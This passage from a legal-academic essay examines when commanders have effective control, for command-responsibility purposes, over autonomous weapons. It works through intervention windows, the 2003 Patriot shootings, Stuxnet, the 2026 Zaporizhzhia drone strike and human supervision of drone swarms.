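| Civilian car at the junction during the flight | Target type | Yes, if the software reliably tells cars from military vehicles |
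| Ambulance, where the software can recognise a red cross but the captain left that setting off | No-strike setting | Yes, if the setting is reliable |
| Ambulance, where the software has no such setting | None | No |
| Tank whose crew are climbing out to surrender | None | No |

In the last two cases, the commander could have cancelled the launch, but he had no way to spare the victims and still attack the enemy's vehicles. But if he knew that ambulances used the road every afternoon, he might have spared them by moving the rectangle or launching in the morning.

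### Judging control crime by crime

The captain had control in relation to the tractor but not in relation to the ambulance, so a single verdict on whether he "controlled the munition" would be misleading. Finding that he did would suggest that he could have saved the ambulance, while finding that he did not would give him a defence over the family on the tractor, whom he could easily have protected.

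The test's wording fits this approach, because it refers to the ability to prevent or punish "the crimes", which in a trial means the crimes charged. But Article 28 also refers to "forces" under a commander's effective control, which suggests a lasting relationship with a unit. Judges usually decide first whether a general controlled his brigade, and then whether he took the necessary measures against a particular massacre. For Buchan and Tsagourias, who treat command as a whole, the missing boundary could mean that a captain who already had control failed to take a necessary measure.

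For soldiers, I think the usual order is sensible. A general who can discipline his brigade can influence all its conduct, including crimes nobody has thought of. If he forbids looting, his soldiers can work out that he would not want them to shoot prisoners either. A munition cannot infer one restriction from another. Once it is out of contact, the captain's power over it consists of the limits set before launch, and each limit rules out certain strikes without affecting the rest. If a court found that he had general control because the boundary worked, it would be wrongly crediting him with the ability to save the ambulance.

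Judging crime by crime makes trials more complicated. The prosecutor would have to identify the missing limit, show that the captain could have set it, and prove that it would have stopped the strike. This approach may also reward an army for buying weapons with few settings, since a captain can't omit a limit that his weapon doesn't offer. That is a good reason to regulate what armies buy, but not to convict the captain of failing to use a setting that didn't exist.

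### The artillery shell

An artillery shell may take a minute to land, and nobody can call it back. Wood uses long-range artillery to argue that control need not continue until impact, since otherwise firing such artillery would be inherently wrong. This is a persuasive point about meaningful human control, but it does not show that a gunner has effective control over his shell in the sense of the Čelebići judgment, because courts do not need to decide whether he does.

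If a gunner deliberately shells a village to kill the people who live there, he is guilty as a perpetrator because firing the gun is his own act. If his captain ordered it, the captain is guilty of ordering the crime. If the captain only knew of the plan and let it go ahead, command responsibility applies, but it depends on his control over the gunner, so the shell need not be treated as a subordinate.

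Launching the munition is also the captain's own act. But he is much harder to convict as a perpetrator, because he did not choose the ambulance as a target and may not have known it would be there.

Tighter limits make the two cases more alike. If the captain restricts the munition to one parking space for the next 30 seconds, and he can see the vehicle standing in it, he has in effect chosen the target, much as a gunner does. The limits then give him about as much control over the result as limits can, but the prosecutor has little need to prove that control, because the strike is the captain's own act. Command responsibility would matter most when the limits are loose and leave much of the target selection to the munition, which is also when they give the captain the least control.

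## Weapons that act too fast or out of contact

A commander sets limits on his weapon before launch. If he has a working link to it, he can also try to call off a strike that is going wrong. But he may have only seconds to do so, and some weapons have no link.

### The intervention window

To stop an unlawful strike, somebody has to notice a warning, understand it and decide to intervene. The command then has to reach the weapon and take effect. The person succeeds only if the steps together take less time than the weapon needs to reach its victims:

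*notice + understand + decide + transmit + take effect < time from the first usable warning to impact*

Suppose the first warning comes 20 seconds before impact, the abort signal takes one second to arrive, and the weapon needs two more to turn away. The operator then has 17 seconds to notice the warning, understand it, decide whether to abort, and press the button. This period is the intervention window.

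A warning is usable only if it gives the operator some reason to intervene. If an airliner and a missile look the same on his screen, the period in which he could act on a warning has not begun, however long he has been watching the symbol.

Here are three cases with illustrative numbers. A missile-defence battery mistakes an airliner for a missile and fires an interceptor at it. A loitering munition dives towards the electricians from the earlier example. A cyber weapon aimed at an army's network has spread to a hospital and is about to shut down the hospital's servers.

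| Seconds (illustrative) | Missile-defence battery | Loitering munition | Cyber weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Understand | 20 | 6 | 120 |
| Decide | 8 | 3 | 30 |
| Transmit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Take effect | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total needed** | **36** | **16** | **172** |
| **Warning to impact** | **45** | **20** | **3** |
| Intervention window | 42 | 17 | 1 |
| Can the operator stop it? | Yes, with 9 seconds to spare | Yes, with 4 seconds to spare | No |

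The margins in the first two cases are thin. If the abort signal to the munition has to go through a relay that adds five seconds, the total rises to 21 seconds and the electricians die. If the battery's operator is busy with other tracks and takes 15 seconds to notice the airliner, he is one second too late. With the cyber weapon, no amount of training would let a person notice, understand and decide in one second.

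The time an operator needs also varies. An operator who needs 13 seconds on average may sometimes need 18, which is too long to stop the munition. So a court should ask how often trained operators manage to stop such a strike, rather than compare averages.

If the link is jammed or absent, the operator's command cannot reach the weapon, so he cannot stop the strike however much warning he has. If the video comes over the same link, he loses the warning as well. A ten-second dropout is less serious because it adds at most ten seconds to the time needed to stop the strike.

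Command responsibility is about the commander, who is often not the person at the console. If the battery's operator has to radio battalion headquarters for permission to abort, and the exchange takes 25 seconds, the total rises from 36 seconds to 61, which is too late to save the airliner. The commander can avoid this delay by allowing the operator to abort without asking permission. The commander's ability to prevent the strike then depends on how quickly the operator acts and whether he does what the commander would want.

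### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft in separate incidents. Investigators treated both shootings as mistakes rather than crimes, but they are useful evidence of how people supervise a fast weapon.

Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it does not fire until an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, the operator can still abort the missile in flight. Hawley is a US Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992.

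Early on 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The plane's identification equipment had failed, so it did not respond to the battery's query. The battery's crew fired, killing both airmen. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from the classification to the plane's destruction, so the two figures may cover different intervals.

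The British inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed. It named several contributing causes. The computer's criteria were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, instead of only those Iraq was likely to have. The Army had trained the crews to react quickly and trust the system. The battery could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

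The inquiry calls this last problem "autonomous" operation, meaning the battery was poorly connected to its headquarters, not that it fired by itself. The word probably has the same sense in an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The briefing urges units to avoid "autonomous fire units" and, separately, to operate Patriot manually rather than on automatic.

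The Patriot crew therefore had time to save the Tornado, and only had to hold their fire. Their battalion commander would have had to hear about the track over the relay, work out that it was a friendly plane and send an order back, all within about a minute. A commander can therefore have too little time to stop an attack even when the crew has enough.

After this shooting, commanders wanted a second check before Patriot fired. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false missile track. According to Hawley, the officer directing the battalion's fire ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a missile that did not exist, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing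 the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

In the official version, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and the command centre all mistook the plane for a missile, and the centre ordered the launch of two interceptors. The accounts differ on whether anyone meant to fire. If Hawley is right, the officer unknowingly gave up his veto because he did not know, or had forgotten, what his order would do in that mode.

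Nobody faced charges over either plane. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that investigators found no negligence by the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. US Central Command said that no discipline was warranted over the F/A-18, but Hawley writes that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in that case, saying he had enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight bias, and doubts that the crew ever knew for certain that they had fired at a plane.

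In effect, the board and Hawley disagree about whether a usable warning ever appeared. Judges in a criminal court could easily disagree about the same thing. They would watch the recording knowing that the track was a friendly plane, and would have to decide how the track looked to someone who did not know that.

### Noticing that the machine is wrong

American Patriot units made eleven engagements during the invasion, nine against enemy missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Although the number of engagements was small, the 18 per cent error rate alarmed the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre. He asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

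Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, attributes the shootings partly to automation bias (unwarranted reliance on an automated system) but places little of the blame on the crews. Tests over the years had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified objects, but the crews' training did not cover this. Crews practised routines until they could do them without thinking, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions.

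The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, adds that Patriot's "largely automatic" procedures suited a war with heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, crews faced nine enemy missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. An operator who assumed that the computer was right about a threat was relying on it in conditions that the procedures did not suit well. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

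Highly accurate automation can make the problem worse. *What is Human in Judgment?*, a 2026 paper on military decision aids, quotes a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when a system was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. The paper suggests that this is mainly a matter of human factors and training. The operator of a munition that classifies lorries correctly 999 times out of 1,000 may therefore be poorly prepared for the one error.

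Studies disagree on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation. Researchers often measure automation bias by counting how often people abandon a correct judgment after seeing a wrong answer from the machine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathologists' use of AI, describes conflicting results. Rice and colleagues found in 2008 that people relied more on automation when they were short of time, while Rieger and Manzey found in 2022 that they relied on it less. The effect may depend on the task, and examining a slide is quite different from watching a dive. A prosecutor would do better to test the actual console with crews trained like the captain's than to rely on these studies.

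Suppose an investigator does this with 50 crews, giving each the electricians and the 20 seconds from the table. If 45 crews abort the attack, the captain's crew very probably could have done so too, and their failure was a mistake. If only five do, the result is ambiguous. The men may be so small on the screen that hardly anyone can recognise them in time, or the crews may have seen them clearly and trusted the software anyway.

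The captain has a better defence if his crew could not see the men. If they saw the men but trusted the software because he had told them never to question it, he could have given a different instruction. This resembles the Strugar case, in which the judges did not excuse a general because of disobedience he had chosen to tolerate. But if the army's training taught the crew to trust the software and the captain had no chance to correct that habit, it is a real obstacle to his control.

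### Impediments and impossible demands

The law does not specify how much time a commander must have to intervene, but it does require courts to consider obstacles such as speed and loss of contact. In paragraph 1857 of the *Popović* appeal judgment, which IRMCT reproduces, the judges said that material ability "necessarily takes into account all factors which might impede" a superior. They concluded that a superior who would be unable to do what is necessary to prevent or punish the crimes lacks the material ability that effective control requires.

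In a footnote, the judges give indiscipline and disobeyed orders as examples of impediments, citing the *Strugar*, *Hadžihasanović and Kubura* and *Blaškić* appeals, all of which were about soldiers. But "all factors" is broad enough to include a jammed signal, a misleading display or a four-second dive. It would be odd for a court to consider whether a sergeant might ignore an order but not whether the order could have reached the weapon.

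The principle from *Kayishema and Ruzindana* that a court "cannot demand the impossible" supports the same conclusion. It seldom ends a case about soldiers' crimes, because a commander who could not stop a massacre can usually still have the killers arrested. After a machine's strike there may be nobody to arrest, so if the commander also could not have stopped it, the prosecutor has little basis for a case.

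The principle does not protect a commander who could have intervened but found it difficult or unpleasant. An operator who needs 13 seconds to intervene and has 17 is under great pressure, but he is able to act. The principle also does not protect a captain who could have stopped the attack but was afraid of wasting an expensive munition.

The case is harder when the commander himself made intervention impossible, for example by switching off the link. Under *Popović*, a court is to consider the impediment, but the passage leaves open whether it matters how the impediment arose. That question belongs with the other ways commanders lose control or give it away.

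### A veto that is too slow to use

Armies often describe a weapon as under human control because an operator can override it. Under the Čelebići test, this is not enough:

1. Formal authority alone does not establish effective control.
2. If the operator needs longer than the intervention window to use his veto, he cannot prevent the strike with it.
3. His veto over that strike is therefore only formal, and neither he nor his commander gains effective control from it.

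This seems right, and it follows from how courts treat officers. Blagojević had formal command of an officer he did not effectively control, and an abort button that never works in time should count for no more than that formal command did.

Hawley's experience offers some practical support for the argument. American policy has long required "positive human control" over systems like Patriot, but Hawley says that nobody ever clearly defined it and that officials accept little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". In his view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated. A court that accepted an operator's presence alone as proof of control could convict the person with the least power over the weapon.

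This argument has the uncomfortable result that the faster a weapon acts, the harder it is to convict a commander of failing to stop it, because the commander can do less. A general who wanted to avoid prosecution might therefore prefer a weapon that leaves two seconds to intervene over one that leaves two minutes.

A prosecutor can also concede that nobody could have vetoed the strike and still argue that the commander could have prevented the crime in another way.

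### Intervening in the mission

A missile-defence commander can prevent unlawful strikes without assessing every track himself, by changing the mode, putting launchers on standby or tightening the rules for opening fire. He may have days or months to do this, from the first sign that something is wrong with the weapon to the next unlawful strike. Patriot had been misclassifying targets in tests for years, so the people who received the results had far more than a minute to act.

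The events of 2003 show both the value and the limits of this reply. Putting the launchers on standby was a mission-level intervention that commanders had time to think about. On Hawley's account, it still failed to save the F/A-18 because the officer did not understand how standby interacted with the automatic mode. The ability to change a setting counts as the ability to prevent a crime only if the new setting would have prevented it.

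In a more drastic intervention after the second shooting, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, forbade the batteries to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. There were no further launches in that campaign. But lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) put the flight time of the Iraqi Al Samoud missile at three to four minutes and of the longer-range Al Hussein at six to seven, and a battery must detect the missile before it can ask permission to fire. Hawley says that the time is often too short for asking permission to be practical. He says the decision took Patriot out of the fight, and that it was lucky no more missiles came.

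This is close to not launching at all, and the option not to launch is weak evidence of control. Semi-automatic mode is a better example of an intervention that could have counted as evidence of control. Against ordinary aircraft, Patriot can defend its area while an operator approves each shot, so a commander who chose that mode could protect airliners without giving up the defence. Against ballistic missiles, Hawley considers the process too complex and too quick for an operator to approve each step. A court would therefore have to ask which threat the battery was there to counter that day.

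A commander also needs some warning to intervene at the mission level. Without it, the duty to intervene is only a general duty to be careful. If a weapon has passed every test and then destroys an ambulance without any sign of trouble, the evening before the launch gave the commander no better chance of preventing the strike than the last four seconds did.

### The first strike and the second

A commander who could not have stopped a weapon's first unlawful strike may still be able to stop the second, because the first is usually the clearest warning that the weapon attacks the wrong targets.

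Suppose a unit launches drones one after another along a road, and each takes 20 minutes to reach the search area and strike. The first destroys a school bus. A scout's report takes 15 minutes to reach the commander, who needs another five to halt the operation. By then 40 minutes have passed since the first launch.

If the drones have no link, he can stop only those still on the ground, so every drone that took off in those 40 minutes will complete its attack. If they have a link, he can also recall those still in the air, though the drones from the first 20 minutes have already struck. So his control over the second strike depends on when that drone took off and whether he can reach it. If he had launched 30 drones at once, there might have been no second strike for him to stop.

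How much the commander can prevent also depends on how soon he gets a report. If the report took five minutes instead of 15, he could stop every unlinked drone due to take off more than 30 minutes after the first. A commander with no scouts and no video might not hear about the bus until the evening news, and by then he may have launched everything he had.

The first strike also puts the commander on notice, but notice is different from control. A headquarters clerk who reads the scout's report knows as much as the commander but can't recall the drones. The commander can ground them even before he knows they are dangerous.

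Even with this reply, the rule leaves no one to answer for the deaths of the children on the first bus. This is a real drawback, but the law accepts the same one when soldiers commit a first massacre that their commander had no means of preventing, although in that case he can have the soldiers arrested.

### Stuxnet: plenty of time and no link

The people behind Stuxnet, the worm that damaged the Iranian centrifuges at Natanz, had far more time to act than the crew of a Patriot battery has. But they could not send commands into the plant's closed network or see what the worm was doing in real time.

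Suppose a state at war released a similar worm into a closed military network, and the worm began tampering with the ventilators of a hospital on the same network. The commander responsible might have two weeks before the first patient died. But if he had no way to reach the worm, he would have no control over it after release, however much time he had.

A weapon without a communications link may still be reachable by courier. Somebody smuggled Stuxnet into the plant, and if the same person could have gone back with a USB stick that switched the worm off, the operators had a way to stop it within perhaps several days. That delay is too long for a dive that lasts 20 seconds, but it could be short enough for a worm that takes two weeks to kill anyone. A prosecutor would have to prove that the courier still had access and that the program on the USB stick would have worked.

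The commander would also need a warning. If no news leaves the closed network, the two weeks do not help him, even with a courier standing by. He might learn of the deaths only from a public announcement, and could then try to save the remaining patients. The enemy's own technicians could perhaps unplug the ventilators' controllers much sooner, but they would not count as the worm's superiors.

### The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia

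On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, crashed into a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. A *New York Times* report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), describes the drone as a weapon that chose its exact target by itself. According to Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone of this kind killing civilians.

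The drone, a model called Molniya, had a camera but no antenna for communicating with an operator, so nobody could have watched its camera feed or called it back. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the same investigation, adds that it was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals.

People had nevertheless fixed a good deal before the launch:

- **The destination.** They programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station.
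- **The route.** They loaded images of the terrain onto its computer, a Jetson Orin made by the American company Nvidia, so that it could follow landmarks.
- **The types of target.** Its software could recognise certain objects, such as propane tanks, and attack them.

Once the drone was close, it selected the object to hit, most likely one of the tanks.

This account comes from Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators, who have an obvious interest in the case. Some independent evidence supports it. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones recovered in the city, and Nvidia confirmed that they were its product. The evidence about the drone that killed the three civilians is less direct because, as Meduza notes, the *Times* did not show the wreckage.

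In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) uses the strike to argue that existing law relies too much on individual intent. Once a drone is out of contact, people's liability depends only on what they did before launch. "The drone operators selected a target category, not a victim", he writes, and a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if their system kills unforeseeably while nobody is watching.

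That is a fair description of the general problem, but Zaporizhzhia is not the best example because the operators chose a place as well as a category. A petrol station is normally a civilian object, although one that fuels an army may be a lawful target. Local air-defence officials told the *Times* that Russia had been aiming its autonomous drones at civilian objects such as pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres. If the operators knew that this station was civilian and sent the drone to attack it, they directed an attack at a civilian object, which is a war crime under the Rome Statute. The prosecutor would not need to show that they could have stopped the drone on the way, or that they had these three people in mind.

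The officer above them would then be a traditional superior with human subordinates. His control depends on whether he could have ordered the crew to choose another target, kept the drone on the ground or had them punished afterwards. The missing antenna affects none of these. It matters only if the choice of destination was lawful and the drone itself made the fatal mistake. In that case, nobody could have corrected it after launch, and any control the commander had was through the settings.

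He may also have been able to learn from earlier strikes. Ukraine says that Russia had been testing such drones in the city since May, and Meduza describes waves of attacks. Once the first drone hit a civilian object, no one could have called off the other five in its group, because none of them had a link. But an officer who learned in June what the drones were attacking would have had days or weeks to prevent the July launch. The reports do not identify that officer or describe what he knew.

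Castellanos-Jankiewicz also says that when drones operate without contact, it becomes impossible to verify what they saw or targeted, even afterwards. The Zaporizhzhia investigators, however, could view the terrain images and examine the code for its target types because the computer was unencrypted. The images and code are evidence of the instructions people gave the drone, which a court would need if the only chance to prevent the deaths came before launch. If an army encrypts its future drones, this evidence will be much harder to get.

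## Swarms of many units

The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was flying in a group of about six. If six drones head for the same area without coordinating, a court can treat each one as a separate weapon. In a swarm, the units coordinate with one another and a person directs them as a group, so he may not know which unit is about to attack which target. Even with a working link and enough time to abort a strike, he may fail to stop it because he was watching a different drone.

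### How a person directs a swarm

The operator of a swarm usually tells it what to achieve or where to look, and software works out which unit does what. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes a method that researchers tried at a field exercise of OFFSET, a swarm programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The operator marks regions of interest on a tablet, and the software turns the marks into a target for how much time the swarm should spend in each place. Each unit repeatedly compares this target with where the swarm has been and moves to reduce the difference.

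Suppose the operator wants the swarm to spend 60 per cent of its time over an orchard and 40 per cent over a road, but so far it has spent equal time over each. Some units will then drift towards the orchard. If unit 17 bombs a tractor among the trees, an investigator who asks why it was there will find marks on a map, a shared rule and the movements of the other units, but no order to unit 17.

In a fully decentralised swarm, no unit or person holds the whole plan. Not all swarms work this way, although Castellanos-Jankiewicz calls drone swarms "decentralized by definition". A team led by the defence contractor Raytheon BBN built another OFFSET swarm, in which a central program called the dispatcher passed on the commander's orders and could choose suitable vehicles near the target area. The vehicles then planned their own routes. A court would need to know which design an army had used,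 because a commander can stop many units through a central program, while an order to stop a decentralised swarm may have to pass from unit to unit.

How a commander gives orders also affects what he can stop. The table assumes that the link works and that he has no other way to intervene.

| Way of commanding | What the commander does | What he can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Individual units | Gives each unit its own order | One unit, without affecting the others |
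| A leader unit | Directs one unit, which the others follow | The whole group, if the followers stop when the leader does |
| Group behaviours | Orders a group to search, surround or follow something | One group or task, including the units in it that are doing nothing wrong |
| Goals only | Sets an aim, such as finding every rocket launcher in a valley | The aim, and with it every unit pursuing it |

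If the enemy shoots down a leader unit, the commander may lose his means of stopping its followers. Individual orders let him intervene most precisely, but they require the most attention. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey of earlier research, reports that manual control produced the highest workload. When people used methods designed for groups, they gave about the same number of instructions whatever the size of the swarm. Armies with large swarms will therefore tend to use group orders or goals, which make it harder to single out one unit.

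A well-designed swarm can reduce this problem. In the Raytheon team's swarm, described in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023), the commander could name particular vehicles, address every vehicle with a certain label, or let the dispatcher choose. Afterwards he could tell a single vehicle to stop or return, or end a whole task by selecting it from a list. So a commander who gives only general orders may still be able to stop a single unit, if the designers have provided for it.

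### How many units one person can manage

Being able to stop any unit is of little use to a commander who cannot keep track of them all. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a measure called fan-out, which estimates how many robots one person can operate effectively at once. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, express it like this:

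*fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1*

Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring it back up to standard. If the neglect time is 60 seconds and the interaction time is 10 seconds, the fan-out, or the number of robots one operator can handle, is 60 ÷ 10 + 1 = 7. After attending to one robot, the operator has a minute to attend to the six others before the first requires attention again.

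Crandall and colleagues present this as an upper bound for identical robots that do not depend on one another. Olsen and Goodrich add that the operator has to remember what each robot was doing, and that each one takes more effort to deal with as the number of robots grows. If the interaction time in the example rises from 10 seconds to 15, the fan-out falls from seven to five.

Fan-out also depends on what level of performance counts as acceptable. Crandall and colleagues explain that a lower standard allows a longer neglect time. An army can therefore get a higher fan-out from the same drones by tolerating more mistakes. A court told that one operator can manage 30 drones should ask how many errors the testers were prepared to accept.

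Even with a strict standard, the formula uses average times, so it does not account for emergencies that coincide. Suppose three of the seven drones begin unlawful dives at the same moment, each with an intervention window of 17 seconds. If each abort takes the operator ten seconds, he can stop the first drone but would finish aborting the second three seconds too late. By the formula he can manage seven drones, but he could prevent only one of these three attacks.

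### One person and a hundred robots

Adams and colleagues answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, based on the final OFFSET exercise, held at the US Army's Fort Campbell in November 2021. A commander wearing a virtual-reality headset sent ground robots and small drones, some of them simulated, through a mock town to gather information and find a high-value target. The longest shifts lasted about three and a half hours.

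Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, speech and other signs of effort, and an algorithm used them to estimate workload every five seconds. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (about 3 per cent) were above the threshold for overload. The longest unbroken overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. On the day important visitors came, the commander tried to keep as many of the 91 real vehicles moving as possible, and 16 per cent of the estimates during the visit were above the threshold.

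Another OFFSET team used the same exercise to test whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023).

Workload is the wrong measure for a criminal court, because a commander can be comfortable when he hasn't noticed that one of a hundred drones is attacking the wrong building. The two commanders whom Adams and colleagues studied had also helped to develop the system and used it for several hours a week, while other people changed batteries and watched for safety problems. Adams told Oregon State University that a commander selects a "play", as a quarterback does, and cannot drive each vehicle.

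The commanders also did not have to tell soldiers from farmers. Printed tags represented the civilians, enemies and explosive devices in the town, and the vehicles identified each one by reading its tag. The team had tried sending live video to the commander at earlier exercises, but it was not very useful outdoors because the pictures were poor, bandwidth was limited and vehicles often lost contact. If a real swarm wrongly labels a farmer as an enemy, a commander who sees only the label has no reason to object.

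The failures at Fort Campbell are more relevant to control. On 17 November, a commander launched a mission plan at 13:31 in strong winds, and drones of one model began falling almost immediately. But the display was not receiving the vehicles' positions, and the commander could not start ordering those drones home until 13:37. On another occasion, the position data was at least half a minute old. "We were flying blind", one of the commanders said afterwards. Either delay would be far too long to stop a drone diving at a bus.

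Choosing vehicles individually also caused problems. The dispatcher sometimes assigned real drones to tasks meant for simulated ones, which could have endangered people in the launch area. One commander therefore had to pick out the simulated drones by hand, and said he felt "red lined" when he had to keep doing this kind of work. Commanders could control single units precisely, but doing so left them little attention for the rest of the swarm.

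More recent work suggests that a sudden change in the size of a swarm can also be a problem. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone disappeared during each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour. Accuracy fell when the number of drones jumped by eight from one clip to the next, but a change of two made little difference.

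The participants were online volunteers, and real software could report a missing drone automatically. But the finding is a reason for caution if a commander who is coping well with 12 drones suddenly receives eight more from a neighbouring unit. Hunt and colleagues also say it is impractical to define one manageable swarm size for every case, because the limit varies with the task, the interface and the swarm's behaviour.

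### Forty targets in four minutes

Suppose a swarm proposes 40 targets in four minutes, and the captain needs 15 seconds to check each one. He can check 16 in that time, which leaves 24 unreviewed. To check them all, he would need ten minutes, or two colleagues to help him. If he had to check all 40 alone in four minutes, he would have six seconds for each.

Whether the software attacks the other 24 targets depends on what it does when the commander says nothing. If it attacks only the targets he has approved, it leaves the 24 alone. If it attacks every target he has not rejected, it attacks all 24 before he has looked at them. An army could describe both arrangements as human review, but only the first lets him prevent any unlawful strike by withholding approval.

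Suppose that the software attacks unless the captain objects, and that one of the 40 targets is a school bus. He can check any target he likes, so a prosecutor could argue that he is able to save the bus, but he would have to pick it by luck. If he chooses 16 targets at random, he has a 40 per cent chance of checking the bus. If he would then recognise it nine times out of ten, his chance of saving it is 36 per cent.

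His position would be much stronger if the display had marked the bus as a doubtful target, because he could then have checked it first, with a 90 per cent chance of saving it. The order in which software presents targets can therefore matter as much as their number. If it lists the most valuable military targets first, the doubtful ones may all be among the 24 he never reaches.

The captain may also have had ways to avoid the backlog. If he could have slowed the swarm, required approval for each strike or added two reviewers, and still carried out the lawful attacks, he had the means to save the bus. The prosecutor would not have to show that he could have picked the bus out from the other 39 targets.

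### Whether a swarm differs from an army

Like the commander of a swarm, a general with 20,000 soldiers can't check what each of them is about to shoot at. Courts have never expected him to, and instead ask what power he had over the unit. In his 2008 appeal, Naser Orić, the commander in Srebrenica, argued that a superior cannot be liable if his link to the perpetrators is "too remote". The judges disagreed, ruling in paragraph 20 of their judgment, reproduced in IRMCT's *Link between accused and perpetrators*, that it is "immaterial as a matter of law" whether control passes through intermediary subordinates. Remoteness matters only as evidence of whether the superior could in fact prevent or punish the crime.

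A prosecutor could apply this to a swarm as follows:

1. A commander can have effective control over soldiers he never sees, if his orders reach them through other people.
2. The law does not limit the means by which he exercises control.
3. The commander of a swarm can control its units through software that divides his orders among them.
4. So he can have effective control over units he is not watching.

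This is a good answer to a commander whose only defence is that he had too many drones to watch. In some respects he is better placed to prevent crimes than the general. If he bars the swarm from a district, every unit that receives the restriction gets it in the same form, and there is no lieutenant to weaken it or hide what his platoon did there.

The objection is that a general's control over privates depends on the colonels, captains and sergeants between them, and a swarm has no such people. A sergeant can refuse to fire on a clinic, or radio headquarters to say that the building is full of patients. He can also apply the general's orders to situations the orders don't cover. The software that divides a swarm's work will do only those parts of the job of these officers and sergeants that somebody has programmed.

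The objection does not refute the argument, because the *Orić* judges did not say that control *requires* human intermediaries. But it means a prosecutor needs different evidence. A court can usually infer from a working chain of command that reports would have reached the general and his orders would have reached the troops. With a swarm, the prosecutor has to prove that a warning about the particular strike would have reached the captain, and that his order would have reached the unit in time.

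Swarms can report failures to their commander, as one did at Fort Campbell through a synthetic voice. But designers have to decide in advance what the swarm should report. If a drone mistakes a clinic for a headquarters and destroys it, its software would record the task as completed. Designers could require two units to agree on a target and have any disagreement referred to a person. This would replace part of what the sergeant does, but it would not help much if both units ran the same faulty software.

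Shared software can also spread one mistake through the whole swarm. If one platoon mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier, the next may know better, but forty drones with the same fault could attack every ambulance they find. An army also contains people who might object to an atrocity, although officers at every level have ordered massacres and concealed them.

*Orić* is also difficult to rely on for swarms, because paragraph 20 refers to the ability to prevent or punish "the criminally responsible subordinate", and no drone is criminally responsible. If Spadaro is right that a machine cannot be a subordinate, the paragraph covers only the people who operate the swarm. A brigadier can control an operator through a colonel and a captain, and the number of officers in between doesn't matter in law. A court could extend this rule to the drones only if it first accepted Buchan and Tsagourias's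 view that machines can be subordinates.

It may also be hard to connect a commander to a particular strike. During the last shift at Fort Campbell, two commanders directed the same swarm. They divided the town between them, but the log did not record who gave each order. If a drone had attacked somebody near the boundary between their areas, an investigator could not have learned from the log who had sent it there. Both commanders might still have had control, because more than one superior can control the same subordinate, but the prosecutor would have to prove what each of them could have stopped.

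### A switch that stops the whole swarm

Suppose 60 armed drones are protecting a camp of 500 soldiers from enemy drones. One of the 60 mistakes a minibus on a nearby road for a car bomb and flies towards it. The major in charge sees the mistake, but he can only stop the drone by landing the whole swarm, and it would take nine minutes to get the drones back into the air. He expects an enemy attack at any moment.

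The major is able to prevent the crime, because the passengers will live if he presses the switch in time. The danger to his soldiers is relevant to a different element of command responsibility, which is whether pressing the switch was a necessary and reasonable measure. In the *Hadžihasanović and Kubura* appeal, excerpted in IRMCT's *Superior responsibility*, the judges said that this has to be assessed case by case. A court could therefore find that the major had control and still acquit him because grounding the swarm would have left 500 people undefended. He would not have that excuse if he expected no attack and only wanted to avoid the trouble of relaunching 60 drones.

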